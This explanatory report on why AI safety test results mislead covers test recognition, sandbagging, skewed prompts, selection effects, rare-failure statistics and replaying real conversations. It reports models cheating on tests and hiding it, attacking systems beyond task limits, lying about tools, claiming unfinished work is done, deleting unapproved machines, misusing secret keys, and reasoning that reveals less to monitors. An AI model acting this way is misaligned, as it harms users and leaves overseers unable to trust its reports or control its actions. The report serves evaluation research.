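Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described the real people it was targeting as simulated, and in the replays it often gave the same reason for continuing its attacks. A model that mistakes real life for a test may act carelessly. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said it is in a simulation. When a model recognises a test, it makes sense to still count bad behaviour heavily against it but to count good behaviour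 much less in its favour.

### Unrepresentative prompts and single-turn tests

Even if a model behaves naturally, testers may give it the wrong mix of prompts. They often use single-turn tests, in which they send one message and grade one reply, because these are cheap to run and score. Such tests miss harm that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence use longer conversations because, in the cases it worries about, the user's intent is usually not clear from any single message.

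Results from one group of users also may not apply to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a developer that had tested only whether the model changed Americans' opinions about public policy would know little about the effects of its health advice in India. The frequency of the model's manipulative tactics also did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Tests without human participants can only count those tactics, so they may misjudge the model's effect on people.

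The wording of a task can matter even more than the choice of users. AISI gave Astra simulated security challenges whose rules did not mention internet access, and the model acted out of bounds on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the rules to exclude internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. If a developer tested only with the clear rules and its users wrote only vague ones, the underestimation ratio would be 30.

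The best protection is to compare the test prompts with real use, by topic, language, length and the clarity of the instructions. Before release, the nearest thing to real use is usually the record of how people used the previous model. If the mix is wrong, testers can reweight the results. Suppose a model fails in 1% of short conversations and 6% of long ones, and long ones make up a tenth of the tests but half of real use:

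rate in the tests: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

rate in use: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%

The tests understate the rate by a factor of 2.3. The developer can correct this by reweighting the existing results, without running new tests, but reweighting cannot account for kinds of conversation that the tests left out completely.

### Harms nobody tested for

If nobody tests for a harm, the developer has no predicted rate to correct. OpenAI was in this position with flattery in GPT-4o.

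Two sets of tests on Astra show how much results can depend on which tests someone thinks to run. OpenAI gave models extremely hard security problems and planted a shortcut that let them steal the answer by attacking systems outside the assigned target. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI also tested Astra before its release, using new simulations based on recent incidents, and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

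OpenAI thus found Astra better than its predecessor and AISI found it worse, although both were studying attacks outside the limits of a security task. Both results could be correct. OpenAI warned that its rate of zero, measured on two planted services, was limited evidence about other tasks. AISI could not tell how much recognising the simulation had influenced Astra's attacks, so its result may overstate what Astra would do to real targets. But without AISI's test, OpenAI would have had only its own reassuring result on this behaviour.

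A decision-maker should worry if every test targets a problem the developer already knew about. Developers can reserve some testing time for open-ended exploration, preferably by outsiders with different ideas of what could go wrong. After an incident at another company, they can ask which of their own tests would have caught it. The final report should also list the harms nobody tested for, so readers do not mistake a missing result for a good one.

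### Changes after testing

Users may get a different version or setup of a model from the one that was tested. Apollo, for example, tested a near-final version of Astra. The developer may later add tools, or a memory that can carry a mistake from one conversation into the next. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that other companies also modify a model when they build products on it, and argue that these companies should run their own evaluations because they are closer to the users.

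System instructions, the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message, can greatly change how often it causes harm. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately tricky office tasks with and without its confirmation policy, which tells a model when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the relevant tests with the policy and 38.0% without it. A developer that tested Sol with the policy and then let a customer remove it would underestimate the rate of unauthorised transactions by a factor of about five. The policy made less difference for Astra, whose rates were 4.3% with it and 6.8% without it.

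Results may be too low because the system tested differs from the one to be released. This cause is easier to detect than the others. The developer can list the model version, tools, memory, permissions and system instructions used in testing, and compare them with those planned for release. If they differ, it should rerun at least the tests that the change could affect. It can also decide in advance which later changes will require new tests, and test some setups that careless customers are likely to create.

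### Choosing the best-scoring candidate

Developers often train several versions of a model and release the one with the best results. This makes the winner's score misleading even if every test is fair. Suppose that ten versions each truly fail 5% of the time, and that testers try each of them on 1,000 prompts. Chance alone will spread the measured rates around 5%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points.

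The lowest of ten such results lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. The winner's measured failure rate will therefore average

5% − 1.54 × 0.69% ≈ 3.9%.

It looks more than a fifth safer than the others, although all ten are the same. In use, it will fail 5% of the time.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect "the optimizer's curse". They showed that people who choose the option with the best estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased on its own, because the chosen option is likely to be one whose errors were favourable. The effect grows with the number of versions tested and shrinks with the number of prompts. With 100 versions, the winner's measured rate would average about 3.3%. With ten versions and 10,000 prompts each, it would average about 4.7%.

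The curse can also let a model meet a release condition by luck. If the developer requires a measured failure rate below 4%, each of these versions has about a 6% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 46%. A developer that keeps adjusting a model and retesting it on the same prompts until it passes runs a similar risk.

A decision-maker needs to know how many candidates there were and whether the reported score comes from the same test that picked the winner. If it does, the simplest correction is to test the winner again on new prompts and report only the second result. If that is too expensive, the developer can pull the winner's score back towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend. Suppose experience suggests that the true rates of such versions vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The share of the winner's apparent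 advantage that is likely to be real is then

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.34.

The apparent advantage is 5 − 3.9 = 1.1 points, so the best estimate of the winner's rate is 5 − 0.34 × 1.1, or about 4.6%.

### Errors in the other direction

Some results are too high, most often because testers turn the safeguards off. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and AISI did it with both Mythos 5 and Astra to see what the models would attempt if nothing stopped them. Such tests are useful because safeguards can fail, but their results overstate the harm that users would cause through the product with its safeguards on. A developer that wants to predict harm in use should run the important tests both with and without safeguards.

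Testers also deliberately choose hard prompts. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. Capability scores can be inflated too, if a model saw the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra on ExploitBench, or if it cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

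There is no reason to expect errors in the two directions to cancel out. The same set of tests could overstate how often users will get help with an attack, because the filters were off, and understate how often the model will mislead users about its own work. Errors in the same direction multiply. If a model recognises half of its tests (a factor of 2), the prompts are the wrong mix (2.3) and the developer picked the best of ten versions (5 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 1.3), the true rate could be about six times the measured one. This calculation assumes that the causes are independent, so it is too rough to replace the measurement, but it gives a rough idea of how wide the safety margin should be.

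### Checklist for reading a test result

| Question for the testing team | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Did you get the most out of the model? | Scores were still rising when testing stopped, or testers had few tools, attempts or days | Test for longer, with better tools and further training, and widen the safety margin |
| Did the model recognise the tests? | Its reasoning mentions tests, graders or rewards | Make the tests more realistic and give good behaviour less weight |
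| Could it have underperformed on purpose? | Scores are oddly low in dangerous subjects, or jump after a little training | Train on similar questions and retest, and do not rely on a monitor alone |
| Do the prompts resemble real use? | Most are short, in one language or unusually clear | Reweight the results and add the missing kinds of conversation |
| Which harms did nobody test for? | Every test goes back to a known problem | Pay for open-ended exploration by outsiders and list the gaps |
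| What has changed since the tests? | The version, tools, memory, permissions or instructions differ | Rerun the tests that the change could affect |
| How many versions did you compare? | The winner's score comes from the test that selected it | Retest the winner on new prompts |
| Could the result be too high? | Safeguards were off, prompts were chosen for difficulty, or the model cheated or had seen the answers | Run the test with safeguards on, use new questions and check how the model reached its answers |

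## Estimate harms too rare to show up in tests

Even after a developer has corrected its test results, the count for some of the worst harms may be zero. A model that gave no bomb-making instructions in 3,000 tests might never give them, or it might give them once in every 5,000 conversations. In the second case, the tests had a 55% chance of finding nothing.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model causes some harm with probability *p* in each conversation. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance that all *n* of them come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is then the one for which

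(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

According to the rule of three, if *n* independent tests find no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the true rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million conversations |
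|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, a developer still cannot rule out 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The true number may be far lower, but the tests don't show that. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tests. If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, the result is a new model, so strictly speaking the count should start again.

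Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. For example, a developer might run 300 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 3,000 tests. If the model does much the same thing each time a scenario is repeated, the developer has about 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The limit also rises when the grader misses real failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

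Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. In a study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A long list of problems that a red team found and the developer fixed is therefore weak evidence that the remaining failure rate is low.

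### From one conversation to millions

The same reasoning gives the chance that a rare failure will happen at least once in *n* uses:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of appearing in a million uses and a 95% chance of appearing in three million. On a service with a billion uses a day, it would happen about 1,000 times daily.

A developer can also work backwards from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose it expects 50 million conversations a week, or 2.6 billion a year, and wants at most a 5% chance of even one catastrophic failure in that year. The failure rate per conversation must then be below about 0.05 ÷ 2.6 billion, or 1 in 52 billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes 156 billion tests without a failure, which is 60 years of the service's own traffic. A service of any size would need 60 times its yearly traffic, so no developer can meet this standard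 by testing alone.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

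Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the popular shortcut of tracking how quickly a program improves as programmers fix bugs, then extending the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) likewise argued that critical software often needs to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

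AI developers have the advantage that they can run many conversations in parallel, and much faster than users would have them, so showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 is practical for many harms. But someone has to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerous, whereas a flight-control program's output can be checked against a specification. For the most severe harms, developers also need evidence other than a count of clean tests, such as evidence that safeguards would contain a failure.

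### Forecasting from how close the model came to failing

A test that records only passes and failures discards useful information, because the model may have come much closer to failing on some queries than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures that the tests never produced. Their method has four steps:

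1. Measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it gets that query. A model that refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 for it, although a single test would almost certainly record a pass.
2. Take the ten highest values, since much of the risk comes from a few queries. Out of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest value is roughly the level that 1 query in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that 1 in 1,000 reaches.
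3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line, as extreme value theory (the statistics of record floods and similar events) predicts for many distributions. Fit a line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The level that 1 query in 100,000 reaches is the forecast for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000.

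For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Looking at queries ten times rarer has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third at each step:

1 in 10,000: 4 × ⅔ ≈ 2.67, and 10^−2.67 ≈ 0.2%

1 in 100,000: 2.67 × ⅔ ≈ 1.78, and 10^−1.78 ≈ 1.7%

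The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, although the worst query in the test set succeeded only about once in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. Another AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and numbers of queries they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

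Some of the misses were very large, however. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Even these errors were small in absolute terms, because most of the probabilities were tiny, but a developer making a forecast would not know whether it was accurate.

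Jones and colleagues also simplified the problem by mostly measuring the chance that a model would write one particular sentence, although it could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the text. They forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were correct. All their forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. A developer with 10,000 test queries and 10 billion expected uses would need a forecast for a deployment 1 million times larger than the test set.

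### Forecasts on real user messages

The method did worse on messages from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested, and one of the larger misses was by a factor of about 60.

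Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Chance affects which queries end up in the test set, and with ten points it tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The highest scores may also follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. But if the test set lacks a rare kind of query that users will send, the forecast is likely to be too low. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The scores of ordinary prompts may not help predict how the model will respond to these 100, in which case fitting the line differently won't correct the forecast.

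This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. One AI model wrote all their queries for a topic from the same instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real messages are. But an offensive first word from a fairly small model is very different from help with a weapon, so the size of the error may not carry over. Developers should still expect forecasts from artificial queries to look more reliable than they will be in use.

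Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by training it so that its worst scores on a large set of queries match the forecast from a small set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. When they left out a rule that stopped training from raising the risk, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training. They have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

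### Making rare failures common on purpose

Testers can also produce more failures than users would and then correct for having done so. This technique is called importance sampling. In Angell, Singhal and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collect replies from this unsafe version, and give each harmful reply a weight equal to

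chance that the real model writes it ÷ chance that the unsafe version writes it.

Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them than the model that wrote them. The estimated rate for the real model is (50 × 0.001) ÷ 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would probably have found no harmful replies in 500 attempts. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers often lack.

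Their results also show that a single refusal proves little. When they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, once each, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Wording mattered just as much. They estimated the chance of a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia at about 1 in 8 million, but when they tried 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance for the worst one was 28%. An estimate for one wording may therefore not help much in predicting what happens when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words.

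Testers can also concentrate on the inputs that cause the most failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million ordinary trials. Using school maths problems with changeable names and numbers, they first learned which values caused mistakes, then tested those values more often and reweighted the results to correct for this. The method cut the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156. It also revealed a difference that normal scores hide: two models that were both over 99.9% accurate had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4.

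*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how testers without access to a model's weights can estimate how rare its worst responses are. They start with random prompts, keep those that get the worst responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, responses as bad as those left after four rounds would come from 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴) random prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate how often a model produces an extremely long response, and they tried this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. But their prompts are artificial strings of text, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. A developer could use the probabilities to compare two models, but not to predict incidents.

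### Different users, determined attackers and shared flaws

All these estimates apply only to the kinds of queries the testers used. Suppose 1% of users have a need the tests left out, and the model fails them once in 1,000 conversations. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, but another 30 million tests of the old kind would not reveal it. Replaying real past conversations reduces this problem, although Eshra and colleagues point out that OpenAI's version of that method is also less precise for very rare events. A small trial release can bring in new kinds of use, but the rule of three still applies if the trial finds no failures.

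Attackers pose a different problem because they don't choose their queries at random. They can repeat a request until it succeeds, change the wording after each refusal, and publish any prompt that works. A prompt that almost nobody would write by chance may then reach the model thousands of times in a day. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. For deliberate misuse, estimating the skill, time and money needed to defeat the safeguards makes more sense than predicting a rate per million conversations.

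Failures can also happen together, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a thousand clinics use one model, a single gap in its knowledge affects all of them, perhaps in the same week if a new drug comes onto the market, whereas the mistakes of a thousand doctors with different gaps would mostly be spread out. An expected total of ten failures in 10 million conversations could mean about ten scattered failures, or a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. In the second case, tests would probably find no failures, and the first months of use might not reveal any either. A developer that has estimated only the average rate should also ask what single event could cause many failures at once.

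Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer does not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that doing so removed many random mistakes but left the systematic ones. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7, which it repeatedly multiplied incorrectly.

Using several different systems helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal these joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe programs that fail together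 once in 10 million hours, so a century of testing would probably find no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI model and a monitor that checks its outputs. Suppose the model produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, and the monitor missed 1 harmful answer in 100 in its own tests. The two rates can be multiplied to get one in a million only if the monitor catches this model's harmful answers as often as it caught the test examples. If the model and the monitor fail to recognize the same kinds of harm, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The developer should therefore collect harmful answers that the model really produced, using the methods above if they are rare, and measure how many the monitor catches.

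## Replay real conversations with the new model

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot knows what its users ask, so it can have a new model respond to real past conversations and count how often the answers go wrong. This method is called deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presented it in June as an addition to stress tests and red-teaming, which remain better suited to rare and severe harms. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, including OpenAI's forecast for one model and how that model then behaved.

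### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove anything that identifies the user. Cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
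4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, fix them, and have another AI model count the cases. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The last step is unusual for a safety test. A developer can check a forecast of 20 bad replies in 100,000 against real use, but it can't check a score on deliberately difficult prompts this way, because users don't send that mix of prompts.

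However, the comparison does not reveal errors in the grader, because a grader that misses bad replies will miss them both before and after release. The forecasts also leave out safeguards outside the model. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of replies would break the harassment policy, but expected users to see fewer because other safeguards would catch some.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

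Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour: 11 kinds of forbidden content and nine others that were mostly forms of deception or evasion. They made the forecasts for the older models in hindsight, but publicly registered those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

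They registered the first set of forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table compares these later forecasts with the actual rates, per 100,000 replies. The last column is the underestimation ratio, the actual rate divided by the forecast.

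| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
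| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
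| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Mentioning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

Most forecasts were close enough to be useful. Across three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and most real rates fell within a factor of two to five of the forecast. The best forecast in the table was for lying about tools, which includes inventing their results. The rate of such lies more than tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low.

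The method was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For forbidden content, Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they had drawn no bad replies from any of the models and so could not show a change. In the one case the replays got wrong, they predicted less forbidden sexual content in GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. When the comparison also included kinds of misbehaviour that the hard prompts do not cover, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

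### The old rates were hard to beat

A developer could skip the replay and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the current one. For GPT-5.4, this assumption was about as accurate as the replay forecast. The replay forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring method gives more weight to common behaviours, and the two approaches would have scored almost the same if calculator hacking had been left out.

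Williams and colleagues point out that the replays did better on the larger changes, which matter most. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays gave a closer forecast than assuming the old rates would continue. For six of the other nine behaviours, the replays' forecast was worse. This defence is only partly convincing, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. But a developer that assumes the old rates cannot predict any rise, and the replays did give advance warning of the jump in lying about tools.

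The evidence that replays forecast exact rates better than the hard prompts is also weaker than it first appears. In the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones registered before the release, the replays' advantage was small enough to be chance. The advantage looked clear in the April forecasts, but shrank again when the team corrected a mistake in how it had converted the hard-prompt scores into rates. Williams and colleagues published all three versions and warn that the final result does not count as a confirmed prediction.

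### Where the errors came from

The forecast was by far the least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had looked something up. In 200,000 replayed conversations, the forecast rate would produce about three cases and the real rate about 70, a difference too large to be chance.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap comes from the simulation. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users ask. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

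This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because it can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating the replies with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses. They have since corrected this. Removing personal details may also cause errors. In April, OpenAI suspected that this step made its grader wrongly flag models for fabricating facts.

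The choice of conversations also matters. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. The team sampled from a long period of past use, and now thinks the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### Whether the model notices the replay

To measure how often a model recognises a replay as a test, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

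GPT-5.2 also rarely raised the subject unprompted. Its reasoning touched on how someone might be grading or overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and a similar share of replays. In conventional alignment tests, it did so in 62% to 76% of samples.

These results come from one model replaying its own chat conversations, and newer models doing more complicated work may notice more often that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work.

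### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chatbot's reply is just text, but a coding agent edits files, runs programs and sends requests to other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Letting an untested model do this on live systems can cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, but blocking its tools changes how it behaves.

OpenAI uses another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own staff. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated version of the same work mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

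OpenAI has used this kind of replay before several releases. In the replays for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, according to its system card. In one case from internal use, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the published observations about Sol's overreach came from replays. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found an increase of similar size, which supports the replays' forecast, although some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of an earlier version of Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that such actions were still rare.

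To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The difference is too large to be chance, and the data fit a reduction of 30% to 69%. Minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but Astra searched for login credentials more often. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

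Could Astra have behaved better only because it recognised the replays? If it behaved perfectly in a share *a* of tasks because it saw through them, and Sol never did, the two models would be equally bad when

34 ÷ (1 − *a*) = 73, so *a* ≈ 53%.

In 9.6% of tasks, Astra wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Unspoken awareness would have to be far more common than that to explain the whole improvement. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model wrote of such a suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

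A more worrying possibility is that the monitor missed more of what Astra did. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and other tests found that Astra's reasoning is less incriminating than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. This concern applies more to subtle misbehaviour, because OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions would mostly be visible without the reasoning.

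The tasks also came from OpenAI's engineers, whose work differs from the public's. The system card warns that the results are more useful for judging internal risk than for directly measuring safety after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, cites the halved number of flags as evidence that Astra is better aligned but omits this warning.

### Public conversations for outside testers

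*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* explains that outside testers usually can't replay a company's conversations because they are private. OpenAI therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older models.

Replaying WildChat conversations gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. It also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Without access to the reasoning, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

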